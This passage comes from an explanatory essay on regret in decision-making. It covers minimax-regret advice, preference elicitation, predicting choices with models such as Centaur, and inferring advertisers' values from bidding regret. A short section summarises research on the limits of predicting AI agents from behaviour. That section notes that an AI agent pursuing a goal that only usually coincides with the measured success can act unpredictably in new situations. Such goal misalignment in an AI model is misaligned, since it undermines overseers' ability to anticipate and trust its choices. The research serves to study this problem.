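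They then kept the two main parameters and tested the model on the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option when a third is added that is plainly worse than it. They adjusted the rest of the model to data that Douglas Wedell published in 1991 and reproduced the effect. This is more impressive, although it still involved some fitting. However, Somasundaram and Diecidue's laboratory study, *Regret theory and risk attitudes* (2017), confirmed that regret aversion predominates but did not find the attitudes to risk that regret theory predicts.

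Even if the theory were perfectly accurate, it wouldn't solve the problem facing Ruth's friend. He didn't know her utility function, and now he would need to know two functions, C and R. Two people might choose the same job, one because she values security and the other because she dreads regret.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Regret theory and counting also both permit circular preferences. Suppose Ruth, a contractor, can work for one of three firms next year, and the economy will be in one of three equally likely states.

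| Firm | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Birch | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cole | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ash pays more than Birch in states 1 and 3, so it has a two-thirds chance of being the better choice. Birch pays more than Cole in states 1 and 2, and Cole pays more than Ash in states 2 and 3. Someone who always picks whichever of two options is more likely to pay more will therefore prefer Ash to Birch, Birch to Cole and Cole to Ash.

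*Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* (Blavatskyy, 2006) gives axioms for this way of choosing. Transitivity can't be one of them, as the example of the three firms shows. The paper also shows that this way of choosing has the structure of regret theory when people perceive only the order of outcomes. This is because, if Q(d) is 1 for every positive difference and −1 for every negative one, the sum in the formula is the probability that a comes out ahead minus the probability that b does. Counting and measuring are therefore versions of the same theory with different shapes of Q.

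The shape of Q even determines the direction of the circle. Compared with Birch, Ash is 1 ahead in two states and 2 behind in the other. If each difference is weighted in proportion to its size, these cancel, and Ruth is indifferent among all three firms, each of which averages 2. With squared regret, Q(1) is 2 and Q(2) is 6, so being 2 behind once outweighs being 1 ahead twice. She then prefers Birch to Ash, Cole to Birch and Ash to Cole, the reverse of the circle that counting produced.

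Regret probabilities still always rank Ruth's options in a consistent order, as claimed earlier. If all three firms are on offer, they tie, each with a regret probability of two-thirds. The circle appears only when she chooses between two firms at a time, because Ash's regret probability depends on which other firms are on offer.

It is less clear whether this makes her a money pump. If she pays for each swap as though the two firms in front of her were the only ones, she can keep paying to cycle through the same three firms. But in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), Loomes and Sugden extended the theory to larger menus and showed that, under their extension, someone with circular preferences over pairs would not get stuck in an endless cycle or lose all her money. This may be because, if Ruth remembers that all three firms are available, counting gives her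 a three-way tie, so she has no reason to pay for a swap.

### What she never finds out

Tom was certain to hear how the risky job had turned out. Suppose instead that he takes the steady job, is content there, and never learns how the risky one turned out. When asked later whether he would choose the steady job again, he says yes. If his friend counts only the regrets Tom could have given what he knows, the probability that he regrets taking the steady job falls from 0.6 to 0. The probability for the risky job stays at 0.4, because he would know if it had ruined him.

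The friend now recommends the steady job. That happens to be good advice, but he would have given the same advice if success had been worth 100 and failure only −10. To avoid giving the same advice in both cases, he would have to give his model of Tom the facts that the real Tom will never hear.

Bonanno adapts Savage's rule to cases where a person can't tell which state is the true one. She regrets an action only if she knows that a particular alternative would have been better, meaning at least as good in every state she still considers possible and strictly better in at least one. He argues that she can't consistently wish she had taken one action in state 1 and another in state 2, because she can't tell which state she is in. For example, a researcher whose paper a journal has accepted doesn't know whether a more prestigious journal would have taken it, so on this view she doesn't regret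 her choice of journal.

Suppose that the person choosing among a1, a2 and a3 learns only what she receives.

If she takes a1 and receives 10, the state could be 1 or 2. In state 1 she made the best choice, so she has no regret. If she receives 2, she knows that the state is 3 and that a3 would have given her 7, so her regret is 5, the most she can have with a1.

If she takes a2 and receives 1, the state could be 1 or 3. Either way, a1 and a3 would both have been better. Her largest regret is 9, the extra points she would have received from a1 in state 1. Action a3 yields a different amount in each state, so she always learns the state, and her largest regret is still 12.

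Savage's rule now selects a1, which had been the worst of the three. Its regret of 20 in state 2 is gone because she will never know that she was in state 2.

Bonanno also considers less pessimistic people, who judge each action by a weighted average of its largest and smallest regrets. If such a person learns the state, the weights make no difference in this example, because each action is best in some state and so has a smallest regret of 0. If she learns only what she receives, she takes a1 when she gives the largest regret more than half the weight and a2 when she gives it less than half.

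This is a plausible description of people, and Bonanno reviews experiments in which they tend to prefer options that keep them from learning what they missed. But it is an alarming standard for advice. Suppose a fifth action yields 5 in every state. If Ruth would learn the state, she could find that she had given up 30 for 5, and this largest regret of 25 is worse than for a1, a2 or a3. If she would learn only that she received 5, none of the other actions is certain to have been at least as good, so her regret is 0 and the rule selects the fifth action. The rule will likewise select any option that always yields the same amount, unless another option is at least as good in every state and better in some. A friend could therefore lower Ruth's regret by recommending jobs that teach her nothing about what she missed, or by keeping that news from her.

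### Advising on a set of candidate utility functions

So far the friend has needed to know Ruth's exact utilities. Boutilier and colleagues apply Savage's idea to an adviser who knows only that the right utility function is in a particular set. In their work, regret measures how much the customer could lose because the adviser is unsure what she wants; it does not describe her feelings.

If U is the set of candidate functions, the largest regret of recommending x is

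MR(x) = max over u in U, and over available options y, of u(y) − u(x).

We can think of an opponent who hears which option is recommended and then chooses the utility function that maximizes that option's regret. The adviser recommends the option x with the smallest maximum regret, MR(x).

Suppose Ruth needs a flat, and her friend thinks that she cares mostly about either quiet or a short commute. He doesn't know which.

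| Flat | Worth if she wants quiet | Worth if she wants a short commute | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 7 | 6 | 4 |

He recommends Z, knowing that she can't lose more than 4 by taking it. He can recommend this compromise because he measures regret. Someone who counted regrets would never recommend Z, because it isn't the best flat under either function and so she would certainly have done better with another. Asking the council to wait came out as the worst of Ruth's options for the same reason.

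A Bayesian would object that the friend ought to estimate how likely each utility function is. If he assigns probability q to her wanting quiet, the expected utilities are 10q for X, 10(1 − q) for Y and 6 + q for Z, so Z is best only when q is between about 36% and 67%. If he is 90% sure that she wants quiet, he should recommend X, which has an expected utility of 9, compared with 6.9 for Z.

Boutilier and colleagues accept that probabilities are useful when an adviser has good ones, but think that advisers often lack them for something as complicated as a utility function. They also point out that the largest regret is a guaranteed limit on the expected loss. Whatever q is, Ruth's expected loss from taking Z can't exceed 4. Some procurement clients have complained about software that was right only on average, because they wanted a firm limit on how much more money they might have saved.

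### Whose units?

The recommendation of Z depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose we multiply the second function by 10, so that the flats are worth 0, 100 and 60 if Ruth wants a short commute. The largest regrets become 100 for X, 10 for Y and 40 for Z, and the friend now recommends Y.

The ends of a utility scale are arbitrary, so the original function and the multiplied one describe the same preferences for Ruth, even among gambles. No choice she could make would show which is correct. The friend is comparing the losses of two possible versions of Ruth, which is as difficult as comparing Ruth's 60 with her neighbour's.

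He could put both functions on a scale from 0 for the worst flat to 1 for the best. The largest regrets would then be 1 for X, 1 for Y and 0.4 for Z, and he would recommend Z whether or not someone had multiplied the second function by 10. But the scale would depend on which flats are available. Suppose there is also a flat W above a nightclub, worth −90 if she wants quiet and 0 if she wants a short commute. The 10 points between X and Y under the first function then shrink to 0.1 on the new scale. Y's largest regret falls to 0.1 while Z's remains 0.4, so adding W makes the friend recommend Y instead of Z, even though nobody would rent W.

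Another solution is to choose two reference outcomes that aren't on the menu and require every candidate function to value them at 0 and 100. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure does this automatically, since its questions compare everything with gambles between the same two outcomes. This keeps the units fixed, but a different pair of reference outcomes might lead to different advice.

Money is a better unit when the agent would value it equally under each possible utility function. If Ruth would value an extra £100 equally whether she wanted quiet or a short commute, the friend can express both losses in pounds. A company buying parts can usually measure its losses in money, but someone choosing between excitement and security may not be able to.

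Counting avoids the problem altogether, because multiplying a utility function by 10 doesn't change which flat is best. However, counting doesn't capture the advantage of Z.

### Asking the right questions

The friend can reduce the largest regret from 4 to 0 by asking Ruth whether she would prefer X or Y. Either answer rules out one of the two functions, so he can then recommend the best flat.

Boutilier and colleagues consider much larger problems. A product with 20 yes-or-no features has over a million possible versions, and no customer will rate them all. They therefore assume that the product's utility is a sum of parts, each depending on only a few features. If ten parts depend on two features each, there are only 40 numbers to learn. The software begins with an upper and a lower bound for each number. It uses these bounds to calculate the most a customer could lose by getting one version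 instead of another. For each part that differs between the two versions, it takes the upper bound for the version she didn't get and subtracts the lower bound for the version she did, then adds up the results. It skips identical parts because they add the same utility to both versions, however uncertain that utility is.

In one small example, Boutilier and colleagues use four features and rules that allow only five combinations. The bounds are wide, and one number could be anywhere from 9 to 17. The largest possible regret for each combination ranges from 7 to 18, and the software would recommend the one with 7. If 7 is too high, it asks the customer a question.

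The software can ask her to compare two versions or to say whether a number lies above or below a certain value. Boutilier and colleagues concentrate on the second kind of question. Under their "halve largest gap" strategy, the software asks whether the number with the widest bounds lies above or below its midpoint, which cuts the interval in half. This strategy has the best theoretical guarantees, but it may ask about features that have no bearing on the decision. Under their "current solution" strategy, the software focuses on numbers that matter to the current decision, and this worked much better in their tests. In an earlier paper, *Regret-Based Utility Elicitation*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues likewise found the best product, or one close to it, with far fewer questions when they used rules of thumb instead of the provable strategy. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the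 Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier compared further ways of choosing the next question.

These results address part of the complaint that Savage's rule is too cautious. If a few questions bring the largest regret close to zero, it hardly matters that the adviser prepared for the worst case. He can also stop asking questions early, once the most Ruth could still lose isn't worth another evening of her time.

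The method helps less when there are few options and the difficulty is in weighing them. Suppose again that the council job is worth between 40 and 80, and that the start-up, with its 60% chance of thriving, has an expected utility of 60. The start-up could be 20 points worse than the council job or 20 points better, so the two options have the same maximum regret. The obvious question is whether the council job is worth more than 60, and either answer would settle the choice. But that question amounts to asking Ruth whether she would rather have the council job or a 60% chance of a thriving start-up, which is the decision she wanted her friend's help with.

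The guarantee also depends on the set containing the right function. Dominitz and Manski similarly warn that, in any decision under uncertainty, people who consider too few possibilities will wrongly dismiss some actions as inferior. If Ruth really wants a garden, the friend's limit of 4 on her loss is no longer guaranteed.

A partially rational agent may have no correct utility function to include among the candidates. Ruth might say after lunch with the founders that the council job is worth less than 60, and after her father's call that it is worth more than 60. No utility function fits both answers, so if the friend accepts both, he will have no candidates left. He can discard one answer, but he would first have to decide which was mistaken.

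## Predicting choices without knowing what a person wants

Ruth's landlord only needs her choice distribution, so he doesn't have to decide which of her answers was mistaken. In the LessWrong post, the distribution is available because an imagined computer is powerful enough to simulate her. Researchers have found several ways to estimate something similar from real behaviour, though most rely on a utility function at some point.

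### Predicting with no more regret than the evidence

Suppose Ruth buys lunch every working day from one of four cafés. We could predict where she will go by counting her past visits, but we would need to observe many lunches, and the counts wouldn't help us predict whether she would go to a café that hasn't opened yet. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2018) uses regret to learn more from fewer observations. Its method is designed for situations in which several people affect each other's results, but it is easiest to follow with one person.

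We begin by describing each café by features that anyone can measure.

| Café | Nearby | Hot food | Visits in 10 days | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 5 | 40% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 40% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10% |

We assume Ruth's utility for a café is a weighted sum of its features, u(a) = w₁ × nearby + w₂ × hot. We don't know the weights, and either could be negative.

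For any given weights, the learning regret per lunch is the utility of the best single café minus the average utility of the lunches. If both weights are 1, the best café is A, with a utility of 2. Ruth's lunches average 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so her regret is 2 − 1.3 = 0.7.

The prediction must have no more regret than her observed behaviour, whatever the weights are:

max over a of u(a) − average u of predicted lunches ≤ max over a of u(a) − average u of observed lunches, for every w₁ and w₂.

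The first term is the same on both sides, so it cancels. The predicted lunches must therefore have at least as high an average utility as the observed ones under every pair of weights. Since this also holds when we reverse the signs of both weights, the predicted average can't be higher than the observed one. The two averages must then be equal for all weights, which is possible only if the predicted and observed lunches have the same average for each feature. Ruth ate nearby on 80% of days and had hot food on 50%, so the predicted lunches must be nearby 80% of the time and hot 50% of the time.

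The requirement covers every pair of weights, including those of someone who hates hot food, because it is too easy to find one pair that explains the observed lunches. If both weights are zero, all the cafés are equally good and any behaviour is optimal. Waugh and colleagues also prove that if a prediction breaks the requirement, there is some utility function under which a person who prefers less regret would prefer her actual behaviour to the predicted behaviour. If we know that neither weight is negative, the requirement is weaker, and the predicted averages only have to be at least as high as the observed ones.

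Many patterns of lunches have the right averages, including the one we observed. Waugh and colleagues choose the pattern with the most entropy, meaning the one whose probabilities are spread as evenly as the averages allow. For one person, the answer always has the form

P(a) = exp(θ₁ × nearby + θ₂ × hot) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all the cafés.

Here θ₁ is about 1.39 and θ₂ is 0, which makes each nearby café four times as likely as each distant one. The prediction gives café C a 10% chance although Ruth has never gone there, because ten lunches are weak evidence that she never will.

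Among all the predictions that meet the regret requirement, the one with the most entropy has the smallest log loss in the worst case. Log loss measures how badly a forecast did. It is 1 if the forecast gave a 50% chance to what happened, and it rises by 1 each time that probability halves.

We can also keep the same θs when the options change. If a fifth café opens nearby and serves hot food, the formula gives it 4 parts in 14, or 29%. This is a reasonable guess unless the new café is a copy of café A. In that case we would expect the two to share A's 40%, but the formula gives them a combined 57%.

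### Drivers, students and hotels

When several people are choosing, the best alternative for each depends on what the others do. The utility of the best alternative can then differ between the predicted and the observed behaviour, so it no longer cancels. Waugh and colleagues consider changes of plan, such as taking the ring road whenever you would have taken the high street. For each change f, they require that

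predicted regret from f = a weighted average of the observed regrets from all the changes,

separately for each feature. They prove that this is equivalent to having no more regret under any weights. The number of observations they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes and features, so the method can work even when there are far too many outcomes to count.

Waugh and colleagues tested this on seven simulated drivers choosing among four routes home, which allows over 16,000 outcomes. The method came close to its best performance after 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred predicted better, but only after 10,000 observations. They then changed the roads and predicted the drivers' new behaviour without observing it. When they added a highway, their method had a log loss of 3.09, compared with 4.18 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.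 Predicting with the drivers' true probabilities would have given a loss of about 2.7.

The drivers were artificial, but the other two tests used real decisions. In one, groups of four students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that became less profitable as more of them entered. The regret method predicted better than logistic regression when both used only the expected payoffs. When both also used summaries of earlier rounds, logistic regression did better with little data but worse with more. In the other test, Waugh and colleagues predicted when six hotel chains would open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties, using 2,205 observations over fifteen years. Compared with a forecast that ignored the counties' characteristics, logistic regression reduced the loss by 2.6%, a method that treated each chain separately by 4.3%, and the regret method by 6.3%. All three predicted equally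 well whether any chain would act, but the regret method was better at predicting which one would.

These gains are useful, though modest for the hotels. None of the tests involved a person choosing alone. For one person in an unchanging situation, the requirement reduces to matching averages, so regret adds little.

The method still assumes that Ruth has a utility function, even though it is unknown. Waugh and colleagues assume only that people prefer less regret, not that their regret is low, but they measure regret with a fixed set of weights. If security matters more to Ruth whenever her father has just called, no single set of weights describes her. The method also uses the actual distances to the cafés, not what Ruth thinks they are.

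### Acting well on bad memories

Ruth's beliefs matter because a sensible choice can look foolish to someone who knows more. If she searches the bathroom for a phone that she left in the kitchen, she may have forgotten where she put it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an agent that reasons well from an unreliable memory. The agent's memories of what it has seen and done decay over time. It works out what is probably true from whatever remains, then tends to take the action that looks best.

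They test this in a simulated T-shaped maze. The agent has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, then walk to whichever arm contains the same object. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of being erased. An agent with θ = 0 looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At 0.4 it lingers to collect more sightings, and at 0.7 it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At 1, it doesn't look and picks an arm at random. Each of the last three behaviors is a good one for an agent with that memory, though an observer who knew nothing about the memory might call it irrational.

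The observer must infer θ from the agent's movements. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.7, and the agent goes back to check the object. If an agent with perfect memory (θ = 0) would do this 5% of the time and a forgetful one (θ = 0.7) would do it 45% of the time, the probability that θ is 0.7 rises from 50% to 90%. The observer updates this probability after each further movement.

Because two agents with the same θ may have forgotten different things, Zhu and colleagues use nested particle filtering, which keeps a list of candidate values of θ and, for each of them, many guesses about what the agent now remembers. After every movement, the program updates these guesses, works out what an agent with each set of memories would believe, and calculates how likely that agent would have been to make the movement. It then gives more weight to the candidates under which the movement was more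 likely, and less to the others.

After 100 steps, the average error in the estimate of θ was 0.0087, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps. In one run where the true θ was 0.4, the program could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 for some time, because the two values lead to similar behaviour.

This is very accurate, but the test conditions were favourable. All the agents were simulated and forgot in exactly the way the program assumed, so the result shows that we could recover θ if the model were right, not that people forget this way. The program also knew the layout of the maze and what the agent was trying to achieve, so Zhu and colleagues still assume a known utility function. Without it, they couldn't tell an agent who went back because it had forgotten the object from one who liked looking at it. Similarly, if Ruth rings the council three times about the pension,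 she may have a bad memory or she may care a great deal about pensions.

### Learning from other people's choices

We could avoid modelling wants by training a program on a huge number of human choices to predict the next one. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, did this with Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made over ten million choices. They wrote out each person's session in ordinary English, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose. They then created a model called Centaur by taking Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained on general text, and training it further to predict the participants' responses.

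Binz and colleagues measure its predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is log loss with natural logarithms. The table also converts each figure into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the choices people made. This probability isn't the percentage of choices the model predicted correctly, and it can't be compared between rows because some tasks offer more options than others.

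| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| A task with three options instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None available |

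For the first row, Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted these people's choices better than the specialised models did. The second row comes from a task about spaceships that other psychologists had rewritten to be about magic carpets. In the third row, the specialised model did little better than guessing among three options, but it had been fitted to a two-option task and wasn't designed to adapt.

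In these tests, Centaur was given the earlier choices of the person it was predicting. Binz and colleagues also had it play some tasks on its own, responding to its own previous choices. In one gambling task it averaged 54.1 points, while people averaged 52.8. In another study, participants had to guess the moves of either a person or a computer program. Centaur predicted the people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the program's 35% of the time, and the participants had shown a similar difference.

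### What Centaur's critics dispute

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was relying on superficial patterns. They took the four tasks on which it did best and removed the instructions, leaving only the record of what each person saw and did. In another version, they replaced the instructions with an order to always press J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks in both versions. When they left only the sequence of keys people had pressed, Centaur still beat those models on two of the four.

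The false instructions are weaker evidence than they appear, because the real participants never received the order to press J and their records show them pressing other keys. A good forecaster reading such a record would expect the person to keep ignoring the order. The results on bare sequences of keys are more troubling, because a model can beat a psychological theory on them without any information about what the choices were for. It can still predict choices because people tend to repeat themselves or alternate, but we should expect such predictions to fail when the situation changes. However, Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the content.

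Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes it as a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition". Science (2025) reported complaints that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses a task in which some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was last rewarded. Centaur reproduces this mix but has no explicit mechanism for planning.

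The landlord can ignore most of this. If Centaur predicted Ruth well, he wouldn't care whether it thought like her. He should worry more about the excess digits, because a program that doesn't share Ruth's limitations will miss the mistakes that come from them.

The psychologists who ran the experiments in Psych-101 usually told people what to aim for, such as learning which trees grow best in a garden, and often awarded points. This is partly why Binz and colleagues didn't have to specify a utility function, but nobody awards Ruth points for choosing the council. Psych-101 also leaves out most information about how individuals differ, including their age and personality, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased towards people from rich Western countries.

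A model of this kind can still help people find explanations. Binz and colleagues looked at a study in which people chose between two products using four experts' ratings. They compared Centaur's predictions with those of a simple theory, in which people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break ties. The theory failed where people had sided with a better expert against the majority. They then revised it so that people weigh the number of positive ratings against the quality of the experts. The revised theory fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and a person could understand it.

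### How far past behaviour can take us

Centaur's success on unfamiliar tasks is encouraging, but success on some new situations doesn't guarantee success on the next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer could prove about an agent's choices in a new situation. They are writing about AI systems, and their assumptions are generous to the observer:

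- The agent maximises expected utility, using a model of what causes what.
- Its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the situation where we have observed it.
- We can see how much utility it got, on a scale from 0 to 1, and we have seen the results of every action it could take.

Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, Old and New. Suppose 40% of patients have high blood pressure. New works for all of these patients, and Old works for half of them. Doctors want to use the system for patients whose blood pressure a second drug fixes at the high level. Which treatment will it choose?

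We know that New works for all of the 40% of patients who would have had high blood pressure anyway, and that Old works for half of them. Nobody has seen how either treatment works at high blood pressure for the other 60%, so each might work for anywhere from none to all of them. The system could therefore believe that New works at high blood pressure for 40% to 100% of all patients, and Old for 20% to 80%.

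These ranges overlap. The system might think New is better by as much as 80 percentage points, or Old by as much as 40, and both beliefs fit everything we have observed. We can't rule out either choice, even though the system is perfectly rational and we know what it wants.

In general, when the change fixes some condition z and the agent has no other information about the patient, we can rule out action d* if there is another action d for which

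P(success and z | d) > P(success and z | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*).

The left side is the worst that d could do, and the right side is the best that d* could do. Suppose 90% of patients already had high blood pressure, and those who had it and were treated successfully made up 80% of all patients under New and 30% under Old. Then New would work for at least 80% of patients and Old for at most 40%, so we could be sure that the system would choose New. Behaviour is therefore easier to predict when the new situation resembles what was already common.

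Observing the agent under more varied conditions narrows the ranges. But if we can tell the agent only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any choice. Relaxing the assumptions also makes prediction harder. When Bellot and colleagues allow the agent's beliefs to be slightly wrong, its maximum possible preference for Old rises from 40 points to 55. If the agent is pursuing something that usually, but not always, coincides with the success we can measure, that maximum can reach 64 points.

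The argument also applies to people, who are harder cases. We can't observe Ruth's utility, and she doesn't reliably maximise it. However, these are worst-case limits, which allow for every belief that fits the data, including some very odd ones. Centaur's predictions in effect rely on the assumption that new people in new tasks will behave much as others have. That assumption may usually hold, but Bellot and colleagues show that the observations alone can't justify it.

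### Why a good forecast isn't advice

Of these methods, only direct training on human choices comes close to predicting choices from beliefs and perceived state alone, but it captures beliefs only indirectly, through a record of what the person has been told, seen and done. Waugh and colleagues' method requires knowing the form of the utility function, Zhu and colleagues' method requires knowing the function itself, and Bellot and colleagues' method assumes that we can observe the function's values.

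Ruth's friend could predict her choices perfectly and still not know which job to recommend. If he recommended the job she was most likely to choose, his advice would depend on who had spoken to her last.

Zhu and colleagues built an assistant that helps forgetful agents by reminding them of what they saw or, for a larger penalty, telling them where to go. It learned to leave agents with good memories alone, give more help to moderately forgetful ones, and give direct instructions to those that would immediately forget a reminder. But it could learn this only because it was given the goal's location and a reward whenever an agent reached it.

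Ruth's friend could do without such a reward by using a forecasting program to run the told-in-advance test. This may work for simple facts, since people often do learn that a company is about to fold. It is much harder to predict how Ruth would respond to knowing the next five years of her life, because nobody in the training data has chosen a job with that knowledge. Her friend couldn't check the answer either, because by the time Ruth knows how things turned out, she will be five years older and no longer able to make tonight's choice.

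## Inferring wants from behaviour that keeps regret low

Ruth's sister wants to use Ruth's past actions to work out what Ruth was trying to get. The usual method is to assume that people act optimally and work out what they must want for their actions to be optimal. If Ruth was still learning when she acted, this method would lead her sister to mistake Ruth's early blunders for preferences.

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) proposed a weaker assumption. It assumes only that a person's learning regret is low, meaning that she did nearly as well as she would have by always taking the best fixed action.

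One application is to the auctions in which search engines sell advertising. Whenever somebody searches, advertisers compete for positions on the page. Each advertiser has already bid a maximum price per click. If someone clicks, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The search engine sees every bid but doesn't know what a click is worth to each advertiser.

Economists had estimated these values by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which every advertiser's bids are the best response to everyone else's. That assumption is hard to believe when rivals may change their bids several times an hour. There may also be more than one equilibrium to choose from. Low regret is easier to achieve, because simple learning procedures guarantee it in the long run, even for someone who sees only her own results. It is also a weaker assumption, since everyone in a Nash equilibrium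 has zero regret but people can have zero regret without being in one.

### Which values fit the bids?

Suppose a florist has spent a week adjusting her bids for search ads. The search engine can rerun the week's auctions with her bid fixed and everyone else's bids unchanged to see what she would have won.

| Bidding | Clicks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| What she actually did | 20 | £100 |
| A fixed low bid | 10 | £30 |
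| A fixed high bid | 25 | £160 |

If a click is worth v to her, her actual bidding gave her 20v − 100. The low bid would have given her 10v − 30, and the high bid would have given her 25v − 160. If her regret was zero or less, her actual bidding did at least as well as either alternative. The comparison with the low bid then means v is at least £7, and the comparison with the high bid means v is at most £12.

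She may not have done quite that well. If we allow a total regret of £10, she could have fallen short of either fixed bid by that much, and the range widens to between £6 and £14. In general, a value v and a regret level ε fit her behaviour if, for every alternative bid,

v × (extra clicks from that bid) ≤ (extra cost of that bid) + ε.

Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all such pairs (v, ε) the rationalizable set. Each alternative bid adds one straight-line boundary, so the set is convex and easy to compute. The bids only partly identify the bidder's value, narrowing it to an interval whose width depends on how much regret we allow.

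### Choosing one value

With many alternative bids, her regret may be above zero whatever a click is worth to her. Suppose a fixed middle bid would have won 22 clicks for £108. She would regret not making this bid if a click were worth more than £4, and not making the low bid if a click were worth less than £7. Her lowest possible regret is £5, which occurs when a click is worth £6.50.

Nekipelov and colleagues want to compare advertisements with very different budgets, so they instead choose the value for which she lost the smallest share of what the best fixed bid would have given her. If a click was worth £6.50 to her, she got £30 when she could have had £35, a loss of 14%. If it was worth £17.33, she got about £247 when she could have had £273, which is a larger loss in pounds but only 9.8% of the total. No other value gives a smaller percentage. The same week of bidding therefore gives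 an estimate of £6.50 under the earlier rule and £17.33 under this one.

They applied their rule to a week of data from nine advertisers on Microsoft's Bing who changed their bids often and so were probably using software. For about 30% of the advertisements in a typical account, some value per click implied almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. On average, the advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated values.

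Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the advertisements with high regret were still in a learning phase. This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it, because nobody outside the companies that placed them knew what a click was worth to those companies.

The same difficulty arises when the method is applied to Ruth's ten years as a contractor. Suppose her sister knows how every year went but not that the steady client was worth 60 a year to Ruth, and calls that unknown value x. The six years Ruth chose the risky client brought her 400, so her total was 400 + 4x. Always choosing the risky client would have brought her 700, and always choosing the steady one would have brought her 10x. Her regret is smallest, at 20, when x is 70.

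Her sister would therefore overestimate the steady client's value by 10. Ruth chose the steady client more often than was good for her, and the method treats part of that mistake as a liking for steady work. Allowing a regret of 60 would widen the range to between 60 and about 77, which includes the true value, but her sister cannot know that 60 is the right amount to allow.

### An auction with known values

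To measure how large such errors are, we need people whose values we already know. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, used an experiment in which they had assigned the values themselves. They recruited 120 people for 24 sessions of five players each. Each session lasted 25 minutes and ran one auction per second, for a total of 1,500. The players competed for five advertising positions, with click rates from 2% to 38%, and could change their bids at any time. The experimenters randomly assigned each player a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click and paid everyone according to their final balance.

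Half the sessions used the VCG payment rule, under which it is always best to bid your true value. The other half used GSP, which search engines commonly use and under which the best bid depends on what others do. Under each rule, the experimenters told players their values in half of the sessions and let them work out their values from their earnings in the rest.

The players never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more often as the session went on, even when they knew their values and the best strategy was to bid those values. But their regret fell over time. In the second half of the session, they earned 10% to 20% less than the best fixed bid would have earned, depending on the condition.

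Losses varied widely around these averages. Players with the highest value lost less than 6%, while those with the lowest value lost over 50%. The correlation between value and relative regret was −0.68. The percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat because players with low values had little to win, but these players also lost more in coins.

Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so they can rule out that the low-value players were simply less capable. They suggest that these players were frustrated. A player who values clicks less than everyone else does best by accepting the worst position, and many kept bidding too much to try to win a better one.

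Nekipelov and colleagues read high regret in the Bing data as a sign that an advertiser was still learning. But the low-value players still had high regret at the end of the session, so high regret may instead mean that an advertiser values clicks less than its competitors do.

### How accurate were the estimates?

Nisan and Noti then estimated each player's value as if it were unknown, by finding the value that minimised the player's regret over the last 750 auctions. They measured regret in coins rather than as a percentage. They compared these estimates with those from methods that assume equilibrium. For each method, they expressed the errors as percentages of the true values and combined them using a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large errors.

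Under VCG, the equilibrium method uses a player's average bid as the estimate of their value, since players should bid their true value. Its error was 23.38%, and the regret method's was 23.37%. Under GSP, the regret method's error was 25.51%, compared with 28.94% and 30.60% for two equilibrium methods. Only the difference from the method with 30.60% error was statistically significant.

The weaker assumption did not reduce accuracy, which is a good result for a method that needs no separate theory for each type of auction. But none of the methods was very accurate. Under VCG, the regret method's estimates were off by about 13% for the players with the highest value and about 40% for those with the lowest. The method tended to overestimate low values because overbidding raised its estimates of what clicks were worth.

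Nisan and Noti tried three corrections. One of them, averaging the regret estimate with the average bid, reduced the error under VCG to 21.73%, perhaps because the two methods have different errors.

They also corrected for the players' position in the auction. Under GSP, the regret method's estimates for players with the lowest value averaged 137% of the true value, so they divided the estimate for anyone who usually came last by 1.37. This greatly improved the estimates. However, they had calculated the 1.37 from the true values, which a real search engine wouldn't have, so they present the improvement as an upper limit on what such a correction could achieve.

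The third correction uses the regret at every possible value, not just the value where it is smallest. This can help because regret often rises more steeply on one side of the minimum. Ruth's regret would be 20 if her steady client were worth 70, as the sister estimates. Her regret would be 60 if the client were worth 60, and 80 if the client were worth 80. A true value of 60 would mean Ruth had made a smaller mistake, so it is more likely than 80 if people tend to avoid large regrets.

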